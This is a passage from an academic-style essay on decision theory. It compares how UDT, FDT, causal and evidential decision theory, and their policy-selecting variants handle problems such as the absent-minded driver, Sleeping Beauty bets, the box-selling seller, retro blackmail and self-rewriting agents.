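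So UDT1.01 can recover the best policy when expected utility has the additive form above, but otherwise it guarantees at most a policy that small changes can't improve. Its author expects this to work well in practice because a large space of policies offers many directions for improvement. That hope is based on experience with similar methods elsewhere, and the $10-or-$20 problem shows why success isn't guaranteed.

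### What this means for FDT

The action version of FDT has the same formula as UDT1, so it can fail with the numbered copies in the same way. The policy version succeeds for the same reason as UDT1.1. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs, one would add a node for the policy, upstream of every output of the algorithm, and intervene there. Each possible value of that node is a complete set of responses, so this version also has to search through those sets.

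Yudkowsky and Soares say that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents. It can matter for a single agent too. Suppose that a predictor knows an agent's algorithm but not which of two observations it will make. She forecasts the probability that it will perform a certain act after each observation, and the agent's utility depends only on those forecasts, r and s:

$$r-100(r-s)^2$$

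Always performing the act is worth 1 and never performing it is worth 0. But an agent that never performs it would get −99 or −100 if it started performing it after only one of the observations. If it considers its responses one at a time, it may never switch to the better policy. One can describe its two possible selves as two players who need to coordinate, but the story contains only one agent and a predictor.

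*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that an FDT agent who knew it would enter certain games would switch to UDT beforehand. The post attributes this to FDT's updating, though an added note says the objection may not apply to the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. But the action version, as they define it, doesn't update either. Even without updating, ranking single actions could cause trouble in an asymmetric game, because players who run the same algorithm in different roles receive different inputs, as the numbered copies do. Supposing an output for one role then doesn't settle what the algorithm returns for the other.

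## What happens when the agent chooses repeatedly or forgets earlier choices?

In nearly all the problems so far, the agent acts once. An agent that acts several times must also account for its later choices when it evaluates the present one. It can treat them as evidence, intervene on them, or forecast them as it would a stranger's. The usual formulas for EDT and CDT don't specify which. An agent that forgets what it has done faces the same question about its earlier choices.

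### Three ways to value a plan

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that alternates between acting and observing for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state, such as an undetected illness or a predictor's forecast, can influence both what the agent does and what it sees. Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations so far, and u(x) the utility it receives on observing x. The value of following policy π from h onwards is

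$$V^{\pi}(h)=\sum_{x}P(x\mid h,\ \ldots)\,\bigl(u(x)+V^{\pi}(h,a,x)\bigr),\qquad a=\pi(h)$$

and the versions differ in what replaces the dots.

| Version | What the agent adds to its history |
|---|---|
| action-evidential | ACT = a, for the next action only |
| policy-evidential | every action that π prescribes from now to the end |
| causal | do(ACT = a) |

The agent adopts a policy only if it will still rank that policy first at each later history. All three versions therefore update on what the agent has seen, and the policy-evidential version differs from the policy-EDT of the earlier sections.

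Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all the actions π prescribes gives the same probabilities as intervening on the next action alone, because an intervention on a later action is no evidence about the hidden state and can't affect an earlier observation. Policy-CDT still differs from CDT because it intervenes on the agent's rule instead of its actions.

### The parasite and the blindfold

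In their main example, half the population has a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor 4 to remove any parasite it has. An agent that doesn't pay meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if infected and 1 if healthy. Being ill is worth −10 and petting the kitten is worth 1. The agent believes it would pet the kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy.

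Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, since having met it and not petted it brings the chance of infection down to 0.02/0.42 = 1/21. The action-evidential agent uses that figure only for the case in which it meets the kitten. The policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on being an agent that wouldn't pet one. Skipping the doctor is then worth

$$\text{action-evidential: } \tfrac{2}{5}(-10)+\tfrac{3}{5}\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)=-\tfrac{30}{7}\approx-4.29$$

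$$\text{policy-evidential: } \tfrac{10}{31}(-10)+\tfrac{21}{31}\left(-\tfrac{10}{21}\right)=-\tfrac{110}{31}\approx-3.55$$

The first agent sees the doctor and the second stays at home. A causal agent would pet any kitten it met, so it values staying at home at −5 + 0.6 = −4.4 and also sees the doctor.

The disagreement between the evidential agents depends on a detail of the model. An agent that meets no kitten still makes a second, meaningless choice, with probability 1/2 for each option. A policy has to specify that choice too, and conditioning on it halves the weight of the no-kitten case, which only infected agents can be in. Without the idle choice, the policy-evidential agent's probability of infection is 0.42/0.82, or about 0.51. Staying at home is then worth about −5.12, and the agent sees the doctor like the others. "If I meet a kitten, I leave it alone" is true of everyone who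 never meets one, so it is poor evidence of health. The same difficulty arises in the post *conditioning on conditionals*.

The choice of whether to wear a blindfold in Newcomb's problem separates the two evidential agents more reliably. Both will take one box if they don't look into box B, and both boxes if they do. Not looking is worth $990,000 to either agent, as before. The action-evidential agent values looking at $501,000, because it initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty and looking is no evidence about the contents. The policy-evidential agent values looking at only $11,000, because it takes into account that it will then take both boxes. If not looking cost $600,000, the first agent would look and the second would pay. The second agent forecasts better, as the transparent boxes showed.

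Everitt and colleagues also calculate that looking and then taking one box has a policy-evidential value of $990,000. The agent can't adopt this policy, because it would take both boxes once it saw the money, but a UDT1.1 agent could.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has passed one, so he makes the same observation at both and any policy must treat them alike.

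If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never does he gets 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, independently, his expected utility is

$$V(p)=(1-p)\cdot 0+p(1-p)\cdot 4+p^2\cdot 1=4p-3p^2$$

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V = 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3.

Now he comes to an exit. Under this plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two-thirds of trips, so 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of the exits he comes to are first exits. Suppose his credence α that this is the first exit is also 3/5.

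An evidential driver reasons that whatever he decides here, he also decides at the other exit. Continuing with probability p is then worth

$$\alpha(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)\bigl(4(1-p)+p\bigr)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives α(4 − 6p) − 3(1 − α) = 0, so

$$p=\frac{7\alpha-3}{6\alpha}=\frac{4.2-3}{3.6}=\frac{1}{3}$$

He expects 1.8 from this new policy and 1.6 from the old one, so he drops his plan. But in the bar he would have valued the new policy at V(1/3) = 1. He has learned nothing since, because he already knew he would come to an exit. If he keeps revising his credence to fit his latest policy, he settles on continuing with probability 4/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19.

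A causal driver holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed at 2/3. His two options are then worth

$$\text{continue: } \tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4+\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1\right)+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 1=\tfrac{8}{5}$$

$$\text{exit: } \tfrac{3}{5}\cdot 0+\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot 4=\tfrac{8}{5}$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is weak support for the plan, because he has no reason to keep to it either, and a driver who exited every time would get 0. However, a 2/3 probability of continuing is the only stable expectation he can have about himself. If he expected to continue less often, continuing now would look better, and if he expected to continue more often, exiting would look better.

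Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning attractive and consider neither universally valid.

### Which beliefs go with which theory?

The evidential driver's trouble comes from combining his theory with that particular credence. The rule that produced 3/5 takes all the agent's visits to situations that look like this one, over many repetitions of the problem, and calculates what share are visits to this particular point. Another rule counts whole runs of the problem instead of visits. It leaves the probability of each run as it was, except that it rules out any in which the agent never gets into a situation like this.

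Philosophers call these rules thirding and double halving, after the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember an earlier waking. When she wakes, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 if she counts visits and leaves it at 1/2 if she counts runs.

An evidential driver who counts runs rules nothing out when he reaches an exit, since every trip reaches one. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p² again and keeps to p = 2/3. A causal driver who counts runs splits the probability of a trip that reaches both exits equally between them, so his credence that he is at the first exit is 1/3 + (2/3)/2 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3, so he wrongly prefers to continue for certain.

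Two bets on Beauty's coin show the same pattern. Piccione and Rubinstein's bet is offered at every waking, and it pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. In Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), the agent says "left" or "right" at each waking, where "left" pays 5 after heads and "right" pays 2 after tails.

| | Value of accepting the first bet | Left against right |
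|---|---|---|
| Planning in advance | −0.45 | 2.5 against 2 |
| CDT, counting visits | −0.30 | 1.67 against 1.33 |
| CDT, counting runs | +0.05 | 2.5 against 1 |
| EDT, counting visits | −0.97 | 1.67 against 2.67 |
| EDT, counting runs | −0.45 | 2.5 against 2 |

The causal agent that counts runs accepts a losing bet because it overlooks that it will accept twice after tails. The evidential agent that counts visits gives the wrong answer, "right", because it counts the second waking twice, once in its credence and again in the payoff.

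Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state the general result, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer. Say that a policy is stable if an agent that believes it follows the policy can't do better, by its own lights, by departing from it in any situation it might reach. For an evidential agent a departure extends to every point that looks the same, while for a causal agent it happens only here and now. Then, for a single agent:

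$$\text{best in advance}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{stable for EDT, counting runs}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{stable for CDT, counting visits}$$

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that the best policy passes the causal test. The post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* formulates a stronger principle, that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. With "best in advance" as the standard for choosing, the theorem proves one direction of this principle for the two pairings, namely that a plan that is best in advance is rational to carry out. The converse is false for both pairings, because a plan can be rational to carry out without being best in advance.

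A small game from Tewolde and colleagues shows why. The agent chooses among L, C and R in one kind of situation, which it may meet twice without noticing, and between X and Y in another. If the lower-case letters are the probabilities of these actions, its expected utility is

$$5\,l\,r\,x+r\,y$$

The best policy mixes L and R equally and plays X, which earns 1.25. Always playing R and then Y earns 1, but an evidential agent has no reason to leave this policy, because changing its behavior in only one kind of situation doesn't help. Always playing C, with X in the other situation, earns 0. An evidential agent would leave that policy for the mixture of L and R. A causal agent would stay, because it needs one L and one R to earn anything and it considers changing its action on only one occasion.

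The first kind of trap is the one in the $10-or-$20 problem. Tewolde and colleagues show that the policies stable for EDT are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game among the agent's possible selves. The policies stable for CDT are those at which small changes bring no gain to first order. For example, if the driver expects to continue with probability q, continuing is better than exiting by (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), which is the slope of V divided by the average number of exits he visits. A causal agent that counts visits therefore in effect uses the slope of the planner's utility function, much as a UDT1.01 agent does.

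The evidential half of the theorem assumes that a choice is evidence only about points the agent can't tell apart. Conitzer warns that it will often be evidence about very similar situations too, as with Dai's numbered copies, and then the proof fails. A different problem arises when the agent has an opponent, because there may be no stable plan to endorse. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a footballer chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again as she kicks. She can score only if her choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper can exploit that, but if both players randomise evenly, she would do better to choose the same side both times. No pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

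Beliefs about location might also lead CDT to one-box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor who simulates the agent. Suppose the agent assigns probability 1/2 to being the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000, and if it isn't, taking one box forgoes $1,000. The causal expected value of one-boxing is therefore $499,500 higher than that of two-boxing, provided that a simulated agent cares what the real one receives. This argument doesn't apply to a predictor who never runs the agent's reasoning, such as the one who looks only at eye colour.

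### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

A CDT agent can regret its own choices even if it forgets nothing. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

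Whichever box he buys holds money with probability 0.25, so he loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = $0.25 on average. EDT and the other one-boxing theories recommend buying nothing. A CDT buyer ignores his own choice when estimating what the boxes hold. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box or the second. The first box holds money with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These sum to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he updates on his own act and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75.

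In the second version, the seller predicts the buyer's choice on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she lets him pay $0.20 to cancel that offer. He can't bind himself to refuse the boxes, and he knows he will buy one if they are offered. He expects that purchase to lose $0.25 on average, as an onlooker would, so he pays the $0.20. He has lost money for certain, when he could have lost nothing by declining both offers. An EDT agent that expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

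This sure loss depends on how a causal agent regards its later choices. In Everitt and colleagues' sequential CDT, the agent intervenes on Tuesday's act even when evaluating Monday's. It would value Tuesday's purchase at $0.50 or more, refuse to cancel, and then lose $0.25 on average. It escapes the sure loss only because it forecasts Tuesday badly. So CDT has at least two natural sequential versions, although Everitt and colleagues find only one.

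Oesterheld and Conitzer consider how a causal theorist might reply. He might deny that anyone could predict a CDT buyer well enough, but the seller only needs to beat chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) tempts the buyer and still earns her a profit. The buyer could beat her by tossing an unpredictable coin to make his choice, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it to buying the box that looks better. The seller could also empty the boxes if she saw him toss a coin, which would give him a causal reason not to.

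He might instead say that the theory doesn't apply to such cases. That is awkward, because its supporters recommend it for how it handles Newcomb's problem.

A better reply accepts the recommendations and points out that other theories change their minds too. An EDT agent wants to take one transparent box until it sees the money, and then wants both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that seeing the money changes the agent's situation, because its choice is then no longer evidence about the contents. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer has merely stopped treating the purchase as a future event and started treating it as his present choice. This answers the defence of the two-day case. The single offer involves no change of mind, and a causal theorist can insist that buying was the best choice given what the buyer could affect, but must then accept that buyers who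 follow this advice lose money on average to sellers who need no special powers.

A defender of CDT could also modify the theory. One modification requires a choice to remain best once the agent knows he has made it, but none of the three options meets this requirement. An agent who knew he would buy one box would prefer the other, and an agent who knew he would buy neither would prefer to buy one. Another modification has the agent choose a whole policy on Monday. This avoids the cancellation fee, but the prediction has already been made by then, so a causal agent still buys a box.

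The most promising repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss gives the buyer a range of probability distributions instead of one. He judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under some distribution in the range, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates. This repair gives up the rule of maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities, on which all the formulas in this comparison rely.

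If he rejects every repair, he can give up two-boxing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the single offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. EDT avoids it, but in 2015 Conitzer published a series of bets, based on Sleeping Beauty, that guarantees a loss for an evidential agent.

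## Does the type of counterfactual still matter once the agent chooses a policy?

CDT and EDT can each lose money by evaluating single acts after updating. Many of these losses disappear when the agent ranks policies by the probabilities it held beforehand, and so do many of the disagreements between the two theories. Write RULE for the agent's decision rule, as in the graphs of MacDermott and colleagues. Policy-CDT and policy-EDT use the same formula as the policy version of FDT, except that each replaces true(ALG = π) after the vertical bar:

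$$\text{policy-CDT: } \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_j U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{RULE}=\pi))$$

$$\text{policy-EDT: } \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \sum_j U(o_j)\,P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j\mid \text{RULE}=\pi)$$

### Where the three theories agree

In Newcomb's problem, all three theories value taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000. Policy-CDT gives these values because the agent's rule causally influences the forecast.

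Choosing policies can also move EDT towards CDT's answer. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes Arntzenius's case, in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win that bet.

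A CDT agent ignores the announcement because it has no effect on the game. It always backs the Yankees and expects to gain 10 × (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2) = $7. An EDT agent that hears "you will win" prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and one that hears "you will lose" prefers losing $1 to losing $2. It backs the Red Sox either way and expects to lose $7. If it could bind itself before hearing the announcement, it would back the Yankees every time, and policy-EDT recommends the same.

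Conditioning on a rule and intervening on it give the same probabilities when nothing that influences the rule also affects the payoff by another route. Otherwise, evidential and causal decision theory can still disagree. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the shared source code influences both players' rules. In some versions of the smoking lesion, the lesion influences both the agent's rule and her health.

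### An agent that rewrites itself

Soares and Fallenstein test whether a CDT agent that can edit its own code could fix its problems without adopting a new theory. Their test case is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both agents may rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

At time 1, the agent's code will determine the copy's code. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and the agent will get 2, compared with 1 if it changes nothing, so CDT recommends the rewrite. At time 3, the copy already exists. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy does, so CDT recommends against the same rewrite.

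The agent has the same preferences at both times, but its choice can affect different things. A CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t will therefore become one that always does what a causal calculation made at t would have favoured. The new agent does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after t, because its new code can influence the forecasts. It still does badly if someone copied or examined it before t.

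### Retro blackmail

Anyone who has an agent's original source code can put the agent in a problem that began before it rewrote itself. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail problem, an honest researcher has the original code of a wealthy artificial agent. She can release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million. She is risk-averse, so she releases it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she gets the code but before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will refuse, and she allows for this in her forecast.

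If the agent would take this chance, she can work that out from its original code, and she does not release the virus. The agent then loses nothing, while an agent that stays willing to pay loses $100 million.

A CDT agent nevertheless turns the rewrite down. Let p be its credence that she will release the virus. Her forecast depends on how an agent started from the original code would behave, and nothing the present agent does can cause that behaviour to change. So p is the same for both options:

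$$\text{rewrite and refuse: } -150p \text{ million}\qquad \text{leave the code alone and pay: } -100p \text{ million}$$

If it were certain that the virus was coming, a CDT agent would even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An earlier opportunity to make the rewrite would not help, because from the moment it starts running, the agent regards the researcher's simulation of it as causally separate.

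According to Soares and Fallenstein, policy-CDT also pays in retro blackmail. They assume that the agent chooses its policy too late to affect the code the researcher holds, which again leaves p fixed and makes paying look better by 50p. Policy-CDT refuses in a simpler version of the problem, where the researcher reads the agent's code and no rewrite comes in between, because a policy of paying would then lead the researcher to release the virus.

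To evaluate refusing, an FDT agent supposes that its algorithm refuses wherever anyone runs it, including in the researcher's simulation. It therefore expects to lose nothing by refusing and $100 million by paying. A policy-EDT agent gets the same figures if it takes its own rule as evidence of what the simulated agent would do.

### When was the policy set?

Whether policy-CDT pays depends on whether the agent intervenes on its current rule or an earlier one, and the same is true of its choice in Newcomb's problem. If the agent intervenes on its current rule, yesterday's forecast doesn't change, so policy-CDT takes both boxes. It takes one box only if the agent intervenes on the earlier rule that the predictor examined.

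MacDermott and colleagues would estimate policy-CDT's probabilities by randomising decision rules instead of acts in their trial. For retro blackmail, the result would depend on when the experimenter installed the rules. If she installed them before the researcher took the code, agents with a refusing rule would never face the virus. If she installed them afterwards, those agents would face it as often as the others and lose more. Both trials measure a causal effect, so the agent can't choose between them on causal grounds alone.

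A causal theorist who wants to take one box therefore needs a reason to treat a rule fixed in the past as something the agent is choosing now. Several philosophers worked on related questions before Dai and Yudkowsky or at the same time.

### Plans and binding

David Gauthier held that an agent should choose among plans and then carry out the one it adopts. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he said that carrying on with a plan is rational if the agent still expects to do better than if it had never adopted it. A hitchhiker who has reached the city should pay, because without a plan to pay she would still be in the desert. Someone whose threat has failed shouldn't carry it out if doing so would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. By this test, the person in the counterfactual mugging shouldn't pay after tails. The test also gives a causal agent no reason to refuse in retro blackmail,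 since a plan can't influence code that someone took before the agent adopted the plan.

The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* also emphasizes commitment. It treats following one's best policy as something like cooperating with one's past self, and as a consideration separate from decision theory.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) describe a case in which an agent's own series of choices leaves her worse off. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, starting with 1/2, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the present one raises her total and makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many. She therefore takes every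 piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had 0 by taking none.

They conclude that Eve's decision theory isn't at fault and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself in advance. Soares and Fallenstein list the case among the forerunners of policy selection, but according to Meacham, the three philosophers were defending standard decision theory.

Meacham rejects their defence. If a theory gives disastrous advice in one situation, it is no excuse that it would give good advice in another where the agent had more options. Being omniscient would help too, but we can't ignore a theory's bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. The excuse would be fair only if no theory could avoid the disaster without binding, and Meacham constructs one that can. It tells the agent to do what she would have bound herself to do, by maximising

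$$\text{CoEU}(s)=\sum_i ic(w_i : s)\cdot iu(w_i)$$

Here s is a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem, the $w_i$ are possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. CoEU stands for "cohesive expected utility". Eve may now stop after some finite number of pieces, and she doesn't need unusual willpower or an earlier commitment to do so.

For Meacham, a decision problem includes the agent's current beliefs and desires, so his strategies depend on these as well as on what the agent observes. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn argues for a similarly broad notion of strategy, because people forget things, acquire tastes and take drugs. A good strategy should protect the agent against later selves whose point of view is worse than her present one.

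The colon in Meacham's formula leaves the type of counterfactual open, but the type still matters. In one of his examples, the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born. An evidential agent takes one box, while a causal agent takes both because it can't influence the forecast by binding itself at any point in its life.

### Spohn's earlier decision

*Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012) argues that causal decision theorists should take one box, although Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. The paper starts from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay an agent $10,000 if a brain scan shows, by midnight, that the agent intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which would cause a few hours of sickness. By noon the scan result is settled and the agent has no reason to drink, so it seems unable to form the intention honestly.

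Spohn replies that the scientist has asked for a decision before midnight. That decision causes both the scan's result and the drinking, so the agent should decide to drink and not reconsider at noon. He also treats the decision in Newcomb's problem as a common cause of the forecast and the act. If the agent decides early enough, deciding to take one box causes the predictor to fill it.

This doesn't make Spohn an evidential theorist. If a gene caused both cancer and the desire to smoke, he would advise people who felt that desire to go ahead and smoke. If the desire itself caused cancer, he would advise against having the desire, and so against smoking.

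Newcomb's agent seems to start deliberating only once it is in front of the boxes, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn suggests that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people can have a settled view about whether polar bears live in Africa without having considered the question. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. The account explains why an agent benefits from having had the commitment, but gives an agent that finds no such commitment little reason to leave the $1,000. *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also reaches one-boxing, but by adding non-causal knowledge to a causal model.

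### Barnett's policy-based causal theory

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford thesis, answers the question of dates directly. The agent ranks propositions of the form $\pi_{D,a}$, "be the kind of agent that takes action a in decision problem D", by

$$EU(a)=\sum_j P(\text{OUTCOME}=o_j\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{POLICY}=\pi_{D,a}))\cdot U(o_j)$$

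The agent is certain that its act will match its policy. It also ignores anything it observed after its policy was set, so it pays in the counterfactual mugging. Barnett calls these options policies, but each one fixes only what the agent does in the present problem, so they are closer to UDT1's single responses than to UDT1.1's complete policies. The theory could therefore fail with Dai's numbered copies if receiving a 1 and receiving a 2 count as different decision problems.

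The POLICY node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is its original source code, even if that was only handwritten pseudocode. In retro blackmail, the researcher has this code, so intervening on POLICY changes her forecast and the agent refuses. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the original code reflects the agent's decision, but that an agent choosing its policy has no influence over that code. Barnett thinks this combination is incoherent.

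The word "implements" limits how early the date can be. In a deterministic universe, the initial state also determines what the agent will do, but it doesn't implement the agent's procedure, so the agent doesn't count as choosing that state.

Barnett illustrates the rule with two cases. In the first, a professor writes a precise algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. What the professor wrote is the POLICY node for both agents, so each should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to build identical agents. Each agent's policy now begins with its own student's design, which doesn't affect the other agent, so each should defect.

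| Problem | Policy-CDT, later rule | Policy-CDT, earliest rule | Policy-EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | two boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one shared design | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Retro blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Prisoner's dilemma, identical independent designs | defect | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
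| Smoking lesion that affects the rule | smoke | smoke | refrain | smoke |

In the first column, the rule dates from after the forecast, the copying or the theft of the code. Using the earliest date instead removes most of the disagreement with FDT, but not in the case of independent designs, where two agents know they run the same algorithm yet defect because it was written independently for each. Anyone who adopted policy-CDT to cooperate with copies will find that hard to accept.

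The early date also weakens the theory's claim to be purely causal. Changing the original code would have had the effects that Barnett calculates, but the agent's deliberation today doesn't cause the code to change. Barnett lets the agent choose that code because it implements the same procedure as the agent now deliberating. FDT also relies on sameness of procedure, although Barnett counts it only where a physical cause links the two systems.

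### Three objections to choosing policies

Barnett considers the objection that an agent can't choose its policy because the policy does the choosing. The reply is that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each matching a decision problem with an act, so an agent that is free to choose the act in each problem is also free to choose the policy.

Another objection is that someone already standing in front of the boxes wants to know what to do, whereas imagining a different policy shows only what kind of agent it would have been good to be. Barnett answers that the theory still recommends an act in the original problem and changes only how the agent values that act.

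The remaining objection is that the theory commits its followers to dubious principles about precommitment and irrationality. Barnett tests the first with a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered an interest last year gets $100 off, but the agent can't remember whether it did, and gives this a probability of p. Registering and then joining was the best plan, with a gain of $50. Joining now, however, is worth

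$$50p-50(1-p)=100p-50$$

so the agent should join only if p is at least 1/2. A theory that had the agent act out the rest of the best plan would tell it to join whatever p was.

Barnett avoids this because "be the kind of agent that joins" doesn't specify whether the agent registered last year, so it doesn't change p. If the policies also specified whether to register, the bad advice would return. Barnett replies that an agent that is unsure of its past act can't be treating it as part of the policy it controls. This is reasonable in the gym case, but it means that we must decide how much of the agent's past its policy covers before we can apply the formula. Barnett finds a similar boundary "worryingly arbitrary" in the smoking lesion case. If the lesion counted as part of the agent's policy, the theory would recommend not smoking.

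The second principle is that an agent can never do better by being irrational. Parfit's story of an armed robber seems to refute it. The robber will shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him too crazy to respond to threats. Barnett denies that what the man does next is irrational, since it belongs to the plan with the best expected result. The man needs the drug only because the robber can't read his policy and has to see proof of it.

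### Can conditioning on the policy replace FDT?

MacDermott and colleagues think policy-EDT is "probably an adequate substitute for FDT". They say it seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. It is also more practical, because one can estimate its probabilities by observation, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure the effect of a logical intervention.

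The claim holds up well in the problems with predictors and copies. Its exceptions depend on how an outside factor is correlated with the agent's behaviour. Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, all of them feel an urge to smoke, and nobody else does. Suppose also that the lesion does not influence which rule a person follows. The chance of escaping cancer is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794 under any rule. With the earlier payoffs, never smoking is worth $794,000 and smoking only when one feels the urge is worth $794,200. Policy-EDT therefore recommends smoking, as FDT does.

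Now suppose that the lesion affects the rule itself, so that 90% of people with the lesion, but only 10% of the others, follow a rule of smoking. Smoking is again worth $1,000 to everyone. The probability of having the lesion is 0.18/0.26, or about 69%, given the smoking rule, and 0.02/0.74, or about 3%, given the other. Conditioning gives

$$\text{smoke: } 311{,}538+1{,}000=312{,}538\qquad \text{refrain: } 963{,}514$$

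and policy-EDT refrains. When Barnett rejects evidential policy selection because it refrains from smoking, this is the kind of case that the objection needs.

Not updating can even make an evidential agent do worse. An EDT agent that knows its eyes are blue takes both boxes against the predictor who looks only at eye colour. A policy-EDT agent doesn't condition on the eye colour it has observed. If its prior treats a one-boxing rule as evidence of some other eye colour, it may leave the $1,000 behind even though it can see that its eyes are blue. Including eye colour in the prior would solve this, but the theory doesn't specify which facts about itself an agent should include.

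Garrabrant went further in the 2021 exchange with Open Philanthropy, saying that to make EDT and CDT differ without updating, one has to "cheat" by giving the agent strange, non-Bayesian beliefs, since a Bayesian agent can use the tickle defence. The lesion case supports him. Policy-EDT refrains there only because the agent treats itself as a random member of the population. An agent that already knew its prior, its utilities and the theory it follows would learn nothing about the lesion from its choice of rule.

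The two independently designed agents are a harder test, because neither has mistaken itself for a member of some other population. They cooperate under policy-EDT and defect under policy-CDT. Garrabrant's claim is more plausible if both theories treat the agent as an algorithm, which he counts as a separate choice. He could also point out that each agent has to be unsure what its own code will output, whereas an ideal Bayesian would know every logical consequence of that code. But an agent that already knew its output would have nothing left to decide. Garrabrant also says that all actual agents fall short of the ideal, so the question of how to evaluate a policy remains. Demski looks for the real difference in Troll Bridge, a problem that depends on what an agent can prove about its own choice.

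## Can a logical counterfactual be defined?

Every logical decision theory relies on the operator true(ALG(x) = a), but a deterministic algorithm returns only one output on a given input x. An agent whose algorithm returns "one box" must still work out what would follow if it returned "two boxes", and that supposition is false in the same way as 6288 + 1048 = 7337. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

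In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that mathematicians often reason from impossible suppositions, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to refute them. They accept whatever follows, even a contradiction. By that standard, if the agent's algorithm returned "two boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

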